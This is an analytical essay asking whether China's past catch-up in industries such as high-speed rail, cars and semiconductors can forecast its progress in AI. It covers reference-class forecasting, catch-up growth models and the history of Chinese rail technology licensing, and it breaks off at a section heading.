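# Chinese catch-up in earlier technologies as a reference class for AI

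## What the comparison with earlier Chinese industries is meant to show

Since the 1980s, Chinese companies have entered many foreign-dominated industries, usually by copying or licensing another company's product, and they now lead the world in several. The usual examples are high-speed rail, solar panels, electric vehicles, telecommunications equipment and internet platforms. Chinese firms remain behind in advanced semiconductors, which are usually cited as the exception. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this history to forecast how Chinese AI companies will fare.

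Gordon (2025), in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*, suggested that AI might join the industries in which China started as a "fast follower" (a firm or country that reproduces the leader's advances soon after they appear) and ended level with the leader or ahead. Two months earlier DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, had released R1, a model that matched one OpenAI had released only a few months before. Gordon attributed China's catch-up to a huge manufacturing base, a readiness to imitate foreign competitors, plentiful talent, and government funding and encouragement. But Gordon also warned that AI might not follow the same path as solar panels, partly because Chinese start-ups had far less investment capital.

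Later versions of the comparison make stronger claims. *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) treated the catch-up as complete and suggested that scale and real-world adoption might now decide the race. *The AI industrial revolution* (Chow, 2026) presented a progression from electric vehicles through robotics to AI, arguing against the old Western belief that Chinese firms can only copy.

All of these forecasts concern a China that is following a leader. A harder underlying question is how much of a follower's progress comes from following and how much it would make alone.

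### The labs at the frontier

The frontier of a technology is the best performance anyone has reached by a given date, and a frontier AI model performs at or near that level. Today's frontier models are large neural networks. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and code, using many thousands of specialised chips, then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. No single test covers all these abilities, so analysts combine several into an index. The index that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched in October gives equal weight to office-style knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

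Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index in November 2026 with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. In October, the best Chinese open model had scored 46, compared with 58 for the leader. The leading model changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023 and that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months.

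People call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI lab DeepMind safety-motivated labs because their founders all gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as an aim. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. An unsigned essay, *Defection logic in the AI arms race*, points out that OpenAI's founders distrusted Google with the technology, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and each departure, however sincere, added another well-funded competitor to the race.

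How well the label still fits is disputed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described companies that have warned for years of extreme danger while their business of building the technology kept growing. According to *Artificially incautious*, they all continue because each believes that others would press ahead if it stopped. The label refers to a company's aim at its founding, whatever it has done since.

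Some critics go further and argue that people worried about AI brought dangerous AI nearer by inspiring and funding these safety-motivated labs. The strength of this criticism depends on what everyone else would have done without the labs. If Chinese companies would have reached today's level at about the same time anyway, the labs sped up the arrival of powerful AI by less than the critics say. But if Chinese companies have mostly reproduced what the labs did first, both countries would be further back without them, and the labs had a larger effect.

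"Everybody else" includes more than Chinese companies. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a work of speculative fiction, imagines a world in which the three safety-motivated labs never existed. Google Brain (Google's in-house research group), Microsoft and a handful of Chinese labs do the work instead. Very large models arrive years later, and progress then speeds up sharply, with hardly anyone thinking about safety. The essay is explicitly not meant as evidence, but it helps to clarify the comparison, because removing those labs would still leave the rest of the American technology industry. China would probably still have had a slower American leader to follow.

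An added lab could also matter even if it invents nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, each shifts some of its share from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

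The belief that China would advance regardless also shapes current policy. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios. Bessent was talking about a China that has already had years to study American models and papers. It may be able to continue alone now even if it could not have got this far without them.

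### Forecasting from a reference class

Anyone who predicts China's progress in AI from its record in solar panels is using a version of reference-class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can be used to predict it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, set out the method in three steps. First, the forecaster chooses a class broad enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough for a fair comparison. Second, they establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how many projects failed and how long the rest took. Third, they place the new case in that distribution. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, makes this last step an explicit adjustment, in which the forecaster judges whether the project is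 more or less risky than the others and how much to change the estimate.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often explained the idea with a story about a mistake of his own, which Flyvbjerg retells. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and every member estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, and thought the current team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team finished eight years later. The expert had already known how similar teams had done when writing down the optimistic estimate, but had been thinking about the details of this project instead.

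Flyvbjerg conceded that the method can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both problems may well apply to AI. The Chinese comparison also usually rests on about six industries, whereas Flyvbjerg worked from hundreds of transport projects. Six cases are enough to give a range and some idea of causes, but hardly enough for a distribution. People also tend to remember the industries in which China succeeded. Comparisons seldom include passenger jets, though China has worked on them for decades and its C919 airliner still uses Western engines.

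A deeper difficulty is that any one case belongs to many reference classes. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, uses the future impact of AI as an example. It suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with other supposedly game-changing technologies that had yet to attract much capital, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would compare it with the evolution of intelligence. They would get very different answers, and each would have chosen his class based on a prior view of how the world works.

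Chinese AI can just as easily be placed in several reference classes. If it is grouped with industries that China entered as a fast follower, it looks likely to catch up. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, groups it with technologies that foreign powers withheld, and so expects American restrictions to speed China up. A Chinese essay published in translation by Sinification as *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* rejects the usual comparisons, arguing that high-speed rail, 5G and nuclear power mainly reflect industrial capability and that AI is not an ordinary technology of that kind. A better theory of probability would not remove the problem, since Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects the rival interpretations of probability, each in its own form, and not only the one that defines probability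 by frequency.

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman advised trying more than one reference class. If the classes give similar forecasts, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. It also helps to ask whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Bullet trains and messaging apps have so little in common that AI hardly looks out of place beside them, but such a mixed class cannot narrow a forecast much.

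### Four milestones and two kinds of leadership

"Caught up" is a loose expression, and the time a country took to do it can vary by a decade or more with the definition. Four milestones make the comparison stricter:

- First copy: a Chinese firm makes a working product, under licence or by imitation.
- Home-market majority: Chinese firms supply more than half of what China buys.
- Parity: a Chinese product equals the best foreign one.
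- Leadership: Chinese firms are ahead of everyone else.

The lag, which is measured separately from parity, is the time between the leader reaching some level of performance and the follower reaching the same level. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after an impressively short lag of months. It still fell short of parity in the strict sense, because by Epoch AI's dates OpenAI had made the next model in the series, o3, public in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. A follower a few months behind is level for most purposes if the technology improves slowly, but if it improves as fast as AI does, the follower can stay a few months behind for years and never draw level.

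Leadership also comes in two forms. A country has market leadership when it holds the largest share of world output or exports. It has technical leadership when it holds the performance record, or when foreign firms copy its designs or pay to license them. The two can differ widely, as in shipbuilding. China builds more ships than any other country, but its yards license the cargo tank designs for their liquefied natural gas tankers from a French company, GTT.

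The distinction between market and technical leadership also applies to AI. Campbell thinks China is betting on scale and adoption. These would bring market leadership, much of which China could win with models somewhat behind the best. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers, under industry constraints and government policy, as pursuing kinds of progress other than building the best models. But the dispute over whether the safety-motivated labs hastened powerful AI is about technical leadership, since it depends on when anyone first reaches a given level of capability.

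### The argument and its missing premise

Few writers set the argument out in full. Made explicit, it runs roughly as follows:

1. China started behind foreign leaders in high-speed rail, telecommunications equipment, solar panels, electric vehicles, internet platforms and semiconductors, and has caught up in all of them except the most advanced semiconductors.
2. AI is like these industries in the respects that allowed China to catch up.
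3. So China will catch up in AI.
4. And it would have done so whoever led, including in a world where safety-motivated labs never set the American frontier.

The first two premises reasonably support the forecast that China will catch up, but they make it only probable. Semiconductors show that the pattern can fail, and premise 2 needs substantial defence. For example, if China's success in solar panels came mostly from its manufacturing capacity, it is not obvious what would have the same effect in AI.

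The claim that China would have caught up no matter who led does not follow from the other three statements. In every industry on the list, foreign firms were already ahead when Chinese firms entered, and there were products to buy, take apart, license or imitate. The history therefore shows how quickly China closes on a leader. To conclude that it would have caught up with a different leader too, one must also assume that Chinese progress in AI depends little on what the leader does.

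Two followers can trail a leader by the same amount for different reasons, and the reason affects whether they catch up if the leader slows. Suppose the leader in some technology improves by 10 points a year, and two followers each trail it by 10 points. One does no research and reproduces whatever the leader had made a year earlier. The other ignores the leader and improves by 10 points a year through its own work. Their records are identical, so past lags can't distinguish them. If the leader then slows to 5 points a year, the imitator also slows to 5 points within a year and never catches up. The independent follower still improves by 10 points a year, so it draws level after two years and then overtakes. Real followers both imitate and innovate, which is why economists' models of catch-up growth give learning from the leader and independent innovation separate rates.

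The evidence on the missing premise is mixed. Of the strengths Gordon lists, talent and state support would still help China if it had no leader to imitate, but a readiness to imitate would not. Liu gives the best examples of China developing technology independently. China built its own nuclear and ballistic weapons after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in the 1960s, its own satellite navigation system, Beidou, after the Taiwan crisis of 1996, and its own space station after American law kept it out of the international one.

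These achievements are strong evidence against the idea that China needs a leader's help, but weaker evidence against the idea that it needs a leader's example. Other countries had already tested nuclear bombs, navigated by satellite and lived in orbit, so Chinese planners knew before spending the money that these things could be done, and roughly how. The safety-motivated labs similarly showed their followers that making large language models much bigger was worth the great expense. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* assumes that somebody would eventually have noticed this without those labs. How far the labs moved the date of AGI depends mostly on whether that would have taken one year or ten.

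## How latecomers catch up, and what happens when the leader slows

Economic historians have long argued over whether a country that industrialises late must repeat what earlier countries did. Karl Marx thought, broadly, that less developed countries had to follow the path of the advanced ones. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. Nineteenth-century Germany did follow England's path, but in several important cases, industry in a backward country grew at a different speed and in a different way because the country was backward.

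Being behind has advantages because a latecomer can use machinery that others have already paid to develop. In *Making a Technological Catch-up* (2005), the Korean economist Keun Lee gives the example of steel, where latecomers could build large, efficient plants from the start because the technology had matured before they entered. Gerschenkron thought that the more backward a country was, the more it needed special institutions to raise capital and direct its firms. Germany relied on its big investment banks for this, and Russia on the state.

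### Learning from the leader

Nelson and Phelps (1966) put the idea into equations in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They began with the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier, probably because they could judge from farm journals and government bulletins which ones would be profitable. Less-educated farmers prudently waited until a neighbour had succeeded.

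Nelson and Phelps then offered two models of how best practice trails the available knowledge. In the first, producers adopt new techniques after a fixed delay, which is shorter with more education. In the second, they improve at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. They preferred the second model because a wider gap leaves more profitable techniques to adopt. A follower far behind therefore improves quickly, then slows as it gets closer, until it is improving exactly as fast as the frontier and the gap stops shrinking. The gap closes completely only if the frontier stops advancing. More education makes the final gap smaller but does not raise the follower's long-run growth rate.

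Absorptive capacity is economists' term for the ability to find, understand and use outside knowledge. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, attribute it to investment in science, universities and technical training, among other things. In their main model, a country with low absorptive capacity ends up further behind the frontier but still grows as fast as it in the long run, because falling behind leaves the country more to copy.

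That may be too optimistic for the poorest countries. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared this kind of model with one in which technologies far ahead of a country's own are harder to adopt, so a follower can fall behind permanently. Using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, they found more support for the second model and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. By 1995, only four countries remained below a slightly higher threshold. So the minimum for a whole economy is low, though a single industry such as advanced chipmaking may require far more.

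South Korea is the standard example of a country that built up its absorptive capacity through imitation. The management scholar Linsu Kim divided its rise into duplicative imitation, creative imitation and innovation. In the 1960s and 1970s Korean firms mostly made cheap copies of mature foreign products, and over the next two decades they learned to improve on what they copied. In *The multifaceted evolution of Korean technological capabilities*, Kim (2004) concluded that strong patent protection would have hindered the early stage, when firms learned by taking foreign products apart. Lee adds that latecomers tend to learn in the opposite order from pioneers, who start with a new product idea, design it, develop the parts and then assemble them. Latecomers start by assembling imported parts, then make the parts, then modify existing designs, and finally develop new products.

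### Three paths and the right moment to enter

Not every latecomer goes through all of these steps. Lee and Lim (2001) compared several Korean industries in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging* and identified three patterns of catch-up.

In path-following catch-up, the latecomer goes through the same stages as the leader in less time. Korean consumer electronics began this way, with Samsung learning from Japanese firms such as Sanyo. Old technology is cheap, and its owners seldom guard it closely, but relying on it usually keeps the latecomer at the bottom of the market.

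In stage-skipping catch-up, the latecomer follows the leader's path but skips some stages. Samsung did this with memory chips in the early 1980s. The Korean government wanted firms to begin with chips that stored about a thousand bits, but Samsung went straight to 64,000-bit chips, just as the world industry was moving up from 16,000-bit ones. Skipping stages depends on getting current technology, which its owners may refuse to sell to a potential rival.

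In path-creating catch-up, the latecomer takes a new technological path before the leaders do. Korea did this with CDMA, a method that lets many mobile phones share the same radio frequencies. The American company Qualcomm had pioneered the use of CDMA for mobile phones, but Korea committed to it early, while others still doubted it. After five years of development, Korean companies and the state research institute ETRI made the world's first successful test calls on a commercial CDMA system in June 1995, according to ETRI (2015).

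Timing matters most for this third pattern. A window of opportunity is a change that reduces the leader's advantage and lets a latecomer in. *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) distinguishes windows opened by new technology, by shifts in demand, and by government policy, such as rules that favour domestic firms. The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued that new technology gives latecomers an opening because, when a technology is young, nobody has specialised equipment or large-scale production, much of the knowledge is still open to anyone with the training to use it, and established firms have money tied up in the old method. The new method tends to perform worse than the old one at first, so an established firm can have good reasons to wait. *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee, Lim and Song, 2005) studied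 the move from analogue to digital television as such a window for Korean firms.

A latecomer can fail even when it has a window of opportunity. Lee points out that it may back a technical standard that loses, or find that nobody wants the product yet. Few latecomers would accept these risks without some early government support.

### Why imitation runs out

A latecomer that copies successfully eventually has less left to copy, and the leaders become less willing to help it. Many latecomers never get past what Lee describes as a "crisis", the stage when leading firms refuse to sell them designs or licences and they must design the product themselves.

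The habits and institutions that help a country imitate can later hold it back. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) models an economy whose firms both adopt foreign technology and innovate. Far from the technological frontier, the economy can do well by investing heavily through established firms and managers, even if some of them are mediocre. Closer to it, picking the best managers and letting new firms replace old ones matter much more. Subsidies and limits on competition can be useful in the first phase, but they make the country more likely to get stuck there. The paper's 2002 version also gave a political reason: firms that profit from the old policies can bribe politicians to keep them.

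Western European labour productivity grew by an average of 3.5 per cent a year in the 1970s, against 1.4 per cent in the United States, according to Aghion's *Why Isn't Europe Growing As Fast As the US?* (2006). European growth then slowed before the gap had closed. Aghion suggested that Europe had kept policies suited to implementing other people's technology, and that the gap widened again when information technology made the American frontier move faster.

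Firms that overtook a leader seem to have become less dependent on it first. Lee (2024), in *Coevolution of Firms with Sectoral, Regional, and National Systems*, reviewed patent studies of three such cases: Samsung, which passed Sony in sales in 2004, Hyundai, which passed Mitsubishi Motors in 2001, and Huawei, which passed Ericsson in 2012. Over time, each latecomer's patents cited the leader's patents less and its own earlier patents more. Hyundai had once relied on Mitsubishi for almost all its engine and transmission technology, but developed its own in the 1990s. Lee chose these pairs because the latecomer had overtaken the leader. Other firms may have become equally independent and still failed, so we can't infer from these cases how much independence improves the odds.

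### A simple model

Two rates are enough to show why this independence matters. Let T be the performance of the frontier and A that of the follower. The frontier improves at a constant rate g. While the follower is behind, its performance changes according to

dA/dt = λA + φ(T − A)

The first term is the progress the follower would make with nobody ahead, at its own-innovation rate λ. The second is progress from learning, which depends on the size of the gap and the diffusion rate φ, the speed at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances. Nelson and Phelps's model included only the second term. Benhabib and Spiegel added the first, and Aghion's equation for European growth has the same form.

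Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's growth rate:

λ + φ(T/A − 1)

If this is higher than g, the follower gains on the frontier, T/A falls, and the follower has less to learn and slows down. If it is lower than g, the gap widens and learning speeds up. Provided that λ is smaller than g, the two growth rates eventually become equal, and setting λ + φ(T/A − 1) = g gives the ratio at which they settle:

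T/A = 1 + (g − λ)/φ

In a period τ the frontier's performance multiplies by e^(gτ), so the lag is the τ for which e^(gτ) = T/A:

lag = ln(T/A)/g

If the frontier doubles every year, g = 0.693. A follower with no innovation of its own (λ = 0) and a diffusion rate of φ = 1.39 settles at T/A = 1.5, or two-thirds of the frontier's performance, which is a lag of 0.58 years, or seven months. A second follower, with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.39, learns from the leader much more slowly but makes nearly three-quarters of its progress by itself, and it also lags by seven months. These numbers are illustrative, but any λ between zero and g produces a seven-month lag if φ is about twice the difference between g and λ.

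The followers diverge when g halves to 0.347, which means the frontier doubles every two years. The table adds a third follower that falls between the other two.

| Follower | λ | φ | Lag before the slowdown | What happens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure follower | 0 | 1.39 | 7 months | Settles 7.7 months behind |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.89 | 7 months | Settles 3.6 months behind |
| Largely independent | 0.5 | 0.39 | 7 months | Overtakes after about 21 months |

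The pure follower's performance rises from 67 to 80 per cent of the frontier, but its lag in months grows slightly because the frontier now takes longer to advance by the same amount. If the leader slowed still further, the lag would approach 1/φ, or 8.6 months. Lee's phrase "you cannot catch up if you just keep catching-up" describes this predicament.

The independent follower overtakes because its own rate of 0.5 is higher than the frontier's new rate of 0.347. Once it is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, so the equation no longer applies. If λ stays the same, its performance doubles about every 17 months. The mixed follower gains ground but never catches up, because its λ of 0.25 is still below the frontier's rate.

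These differences also change how long the frontier takes to reach a given level of performance. Without a slowdown, it would take three years to reach eight times its starting level. With the slowdown, it would take six years if the leader has only a pure follower behind it, and about 4.7 years with the independent follower, which takes over the lead partway.

### Why a steady lag is weak evidence

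The lag in Chinese AI could therefore be short and stable whether China depends almost entirely on American advances or hardly needs them.

Seeing how a follower fares when the leader becomes more secretive would not settle the matter either. If φ halves while the frontier still doubles yearly, the pure and independent followers both end up about 12 months behind, though the pure follower falls back sooner. A complete cut-off would be more informative, because with φ at zero the pure follower stops improving, while the independent one continues at 0.5 a year and loses ground gradually.

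Earlier industries are useful mainly as evidence about λ, the follower's own-innovation rate. In this model a follower can overtake only if λ exceeds g, the leaders' rate of progress, so a Chinese industry that takes technical leadership must at some point have had λ above g. Market leadership is much weaker evidence, because a firm can win it through low costs while still copying its technology.

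Even technical leadership shows only how λ compared with g in that industry. If the frontier improves by 5 per cent a year, a λ of 6 per cent is enough to overtake eventually, but the same λ would make almost no difference in a technology that doubles yearly. Before applying a past success to AI, one has to ask whether the Chinese firms innovated quickly or the foreign leaders had slowed down.

Korean firms could innovate in the 1990s partly because they had spent the 1960s and 1970s copying. Past learning can raise a follower's present λ, so followers are much better placed if the leader slows after they have learned from it for 20 years than if it had never advanced.

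### What the model leaves out

The equation has one leader, but a real follower can usually learn from several leading firms. If the best of them disappeared, the frontier would drop back to the next best and continue at whatever pace that firm could manage. The loss could be small if the runner-up was close behind and working independently, or large if it had been imitating the firm that disappeared.

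It also treats progress as a matter of knowledge alone. Some industries depend on a chokepoint, an input that only a few foreign suppliers make and that their governments can withhold. A follower may understand exactly how the leader built a product and still lack the machines to build it. Losing such an input can lower both rates, since the follower needs equipment to run its own experiments as well as to copy.

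Finally, the model fixes λ and φ, whereas real firms and governments choose how much to spend on innovation and imitation. Benhabib and Spiegel show that researchers are better used on imitation when the gap is wide and on innovation when it is narrow. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2012), in *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation*, find that such choices can divide an economy into innovators and imitators. A pure follower may therefore be able to innovate but find it cheaper to copy. If the leader slowed and left less to copy, the follower could move its researchers to original work, and its λ would rise.

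But the leader's slowdown could also lower λ, because the follower would lose the benefit of a leader's example, which helped China's nuclear and space programmes and which Samsung had when it took a large risk on 64,000-bit memory chips. A firm without a leader must persuade its investors or government to keep paying for experiments before it knows whether the product is possible or whether anyone will buy it.

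## High-speed rail and the purchase of foreign designs

Japan opened the first high-speed line in 1964, which gave China's railway engineers an example to follow long before they had a fast train of their own. By 2004, when the Chinese government approved a national network, companies from Japan, Germany, France and Canada had proven trains to sell, and China licensed designs from all four. Within a few years, Chinese factories were modifying the designs. By 2017 they were building trains to a Chinese standard, and these trains ran faster in daily service than any other wheeled trains in the world.

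### Chinese trains before 2004

The Ministry of Railways had wanted a fast line between Beijing and Shanghai since the early 1990s. *Planning Like a State* (Yan, 2020) describes two long arguments that delayed it. Critics first objected that a new line would cost as much as 52.3 billion yuan, while electrifying the existing one would cost 2.2 billion. Later, Premier Zhu Rongji became interested in maglev trains, which magnets lift off the track, and the ministry had to argue for conventional wheeled trains. The State Council, China's cabinet, kept postponing a decision.

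Regional railway bureaus and train factories meanwhile developed several fast trains with little money. The best known, the China Star, was intended for a new line between Qinhuangdao and Shenyang and reached 321.5 km/h in testing. But its axles overheated during trials and the railway had to limit its speed, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026). Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, write that Chinese manufacturers could not produce trains faster than 200 km/h before 2004. That is fair if it refers to making reliable trains in quantity, but the China Star prototype had gone much faster.

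### The ministry as the only buyer

The State Council approved the national network in January 2004, and the new railways minister, Liu Zhijun, dropped the domestic designs in favour of foreign ones. The official formula was to import, digest, absorb and "re-innovate".

Chen and Tang, two political scientists, credit the plan's success to the ministry's control over purchasing. The ministry took the right to buy trains away from regional bureaus, which left foreign companies with only one possible customer in China. According to Yan, it picked two factories, Sifang in Qingdao and another in Changchun, to negotiate with the foreign companies. It made them negotiate in Beijing under its supervision and threatened to stop buying from any factory that approached a foreign firm privately. The tender admitted only Chinese companies that had obtained mature technology for 200 km/h trains. None had,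 so they had to get it from foreign companies, which could not bid alone.

The ministry then checked whether the Chinese partner had mastered the technology. If it judged that the transfer had failed, it would refuse to pay for the trains.

Barrett (2014), in *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, lists the main orders that followed:

| Foreign company | Original design | Chinese version | Chinese factory | Trains ordered |
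|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardier (Canada) | Regina | CRH1 | Joint venture with Sifang | 40 |
| Kawasaki (Japan) | E2 Shinkansen | CRH2 | Sifang | 60 |
| Alstom (France) | New Pendolino | CRH5 | Changchun | 60 |
| Siemens (Germany) | ICE3 / Velaro | CRH3 | Tangshan | 60 |

The Kawasaki order shows how production moved to China. Three trains arrived complete from Japan, six arrived in parts for assembly in China, and Sifang manufactured the other 51.

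Siemens missed the first round in 2004. It asked for 350 million yuan per train and 390 million euros for the technology, while the ministry's negotiator, Zhang Shuguang, wanted to pay 250 million yuan and less than 150 million euros. Siemens refused, and Alstom took its place after two hours of talks. When Siemens returned in 2005, it accepted 250 million yuan per train and only 80 million euros for the technology, this time for 300 km/h trains. Chen and Tang attribute these reductions to the ministry's bargaining power. Measuring from Siemens's opening demands exaggerates the discount, but a seller with other Chinese customers would hardly have come down so far.

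*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes a typical licensing contract, drawing on ministry reports and interviews with engineers. The contract covered blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training and the joint design of a version adapted to China, but not the principles of the design or the data behind them. Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why", and had to work backwards from the finished train if they wanted to change it.

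### From licensed trains to a Chinese standard

After 2005 the ministry made no more bulk purchases from foreign manufacturers. In February 2008 it signed a plan with the Ministry of Science and Technology to develop trains for 350 km/h and above, secure Chinese patents on them and export them. The plan brought in 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories and engineering centres. Yan puts the two ministries' combined funding for the plan at three billion yuan, while Barrett puts the science ministry's share alone at nearly ten billion.

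Much of the work was finding out why the imported designs behaved as they did. For example, Changchun's engineers, who had Alstom's technology, had repeated wheel-rail fractures. Researchers at Southwest Jiaotong University built a mathematical model of the forces involved, and the engineers used it to correct the design.

The ministry also kept three factories competing for its orders, while allowing them a fairly safe profit margin of about 15 per cent to spend on research. The competition put pressure on Sifang, because Kawasaki had licensed it a 200 km/h train while its rivals had access to faster designs. Sifang developed the Kawasaki design to run at over 300 km/h, and then produced the CRH380A, which entered service in 2010. A longer version reached 486.1 km/h in a test that December. This was a record only for trains close to those that carry passengers, since a specially modified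 French train had reached 574.8 km/h in 2007.

By then China had two incompatible families of fast trains, one descended from Kawasaki's design and the other from Siemens's. The ministry's research academy set out to replace both with a single standard. Officials, engineers and manufacturers voted on each specification, choosing among approaches learned from all four foreign suppliers. They gave the eight-car train four powered cars, as in the Siemens family, rather than the Kawasaki family's six. The factories produced the first trains in 2015, and the new model, later named the CR400 or Fuxing, began carrying passengers in August 2016. About 84 per cent of its 254 technical standards were Chinese.

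### Why the same bargain failed with cars

China had already tried to trade market access for technology in the car industry, with much worse results. Foreign carmakers formed joint ventures with Chinese companies from the 1980s, and a 1994 policy made learning from the foreign firms an explicit aim. Ten years later, Chinese manufacturers still could not design a new model on their own. According to Chen and Tang's figures, foreign companies accounted for about 80 per cent of the value of engines made in China from 2004 to 2013.

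Chen and Tang blame a lack of coordination. Responsibility for cars passed between a trade association, a state company and various departments too junior to give orders to local governments. The central government wanted a few large manufacturers, but the city of Wuhu secretly set up its own, Chery, and many other places did much the same. China had roughly 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. They competed for foreign partners, which gave those partners the bargaining power that the railway ministry had kept for itself. Most were also too small to do serious research. In 2001, 60 per cent made fewer than 5,000 vehicles, and the industry spent less than 2 per cent of its sales on research and development each year from 1998 to 2014. The joint ventures could afford more research, but they made good money assembling old models and had little reason to design new ones.

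Noahpinion's *Where China is beating the world* gives a different explanation. Combustion engines depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers have and blueprints don't record. The old carmakers had decades of it, as well as established brands and dealers. Trains involve tacit knowledge too, but a railway ministry can order 60 trains from a factory that is still learning, whereas a carmaker has to persuade millions of households to buy its early models. The two industries differ in so many ways that it is impossible to say how much of the contrast is due to coordination. Chinese electric cars later succeeded without a ministry buying them all, so a single coordinating agency can hardly be necessary in every industry.

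### Imports or earlier skill

The decision to buy foreign trains was controversial in China. In June 2005, Liu's predecessor as minister, Fu Zhihuan, and more than 50 members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering asked the State Council to suspend the transfers and support domestic trains. In *中国高速铁路创新发展的哲学思考*, an essay on the philosophy of rail innovation, Fu (2021) still gives the earlier projects much of the credit, because engineers who trained on the Qinhuangdao–Shenyang line went on to build the later network. *Evaluating the conditions for China's 4th Industrial Revolution plan* (Chan, 2016) likewise lists an existing industry able to absorb foreign technology as one of two main reasons for success. According to Xinmin Weekly, even the faulty China Star helped in the negotiations because it showed the foreign companies that China had an alternative.

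The best evidence that the imported designs helped comes from patents. Lin and colleagues compared cities and fields of technology that received foreign rail designs with those that did not, before and after 2004. Patent applications rose by 42 per cent more in those that received the designs. The figure was still 20 per cent after they removed the train manufacturers and the ministry's direct suppliers, whose applications might have grown just because the ministry was ordering so many trains. The overall increase was larger for utility models, a Chinese category of patent for modest technical improvements, than for invention patents.

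These results are consistent with Fu. The foreign designs went to established train factories, so the study measures what the designs added to existing skill and cannot show what they would have achieved without that skill. They might have achieved little, since joint ventures in the car industry imported designs for longer and learned much less from them.

Without any foreign sellers, China would probably still have built fast trains, but later. Zhang, who was in charge of the purchases, thought China might have needed more than a decade to catch up by itself, though he had a motive to exaggerate. Still, although the China Star had already reached the necessary speed, it lacked reliability, which takes years of testing and operation to achieve. The imports seem to have saved China most of that time.

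### Innovation or copying

Kawasaki came to regret its licence. Harada Takuma, a Kawasaki manager, said the agreement allowed China to use the technology only at home (Fitzpatrick 2013, *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train*). By then, Sifang's parent company was offering its trains abroad and applying for foreign patents. The applications covered train assemblies, bodies and suspension parts, according to *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims* (China Economic Review). Kawasaki's chairman had threatened legal action if the applications broke the agreement.

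The railways ministry answered that Kawasaki had transferred only a 200 km/h train and that the Chinese company had developed the faster ones itself, as CNIPA's *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'* reports. Cao Jianlin, the vice-minister of science, added that Chinese companies had paid for the technology under contract and that if Kawasaki believed its accusation, "it should have sued". Kawasaki had planned to sue but decided against it, so no court ruled on the contract. That decision does not prove much, because a company that hopes for more Chinese orders has good reason to avoid suing a Chinese state firm.

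A company can greatly improve a design and still break the terms on which it got it, so whether the trains were original is a separate question. In 2010, Alstom's regional head estimated that about 90 per cent of the technology in use in China came from foreign partners or foreign equipment. Experts quoted by Knowledge at Wharton said that China had at best integrated its partners' technology, and that the CRH380A was basically the same as the CRH2 and its Japanese ancestors. The ministry openly described its method as "re-innovating foreign high-speed train technology", in a statement summarised by Planetizen's *Chinese HSR Producers Accused of Copying Technology* (2010). Both sides therefore agreed that the trains came from foreign designs. The CRH380A is best described as a heavily developed Kawasaki design, while the CR400 can much more plausibly be called Chinese.

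*Heading Off Track* (2021), a report from the American technology policy institute ITIF, judged Chinese rail firms "less innovative" than their foreign rivals and argued that they had slowed progress in the whole industry by taking sales from those rivals. If this is right, a follower can slow the leader's progress as well as learn from it, which would make overtaking easier. But the speed of foreign trains had been rising only very slowly before China entered the market.

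### The Wenzhou collision

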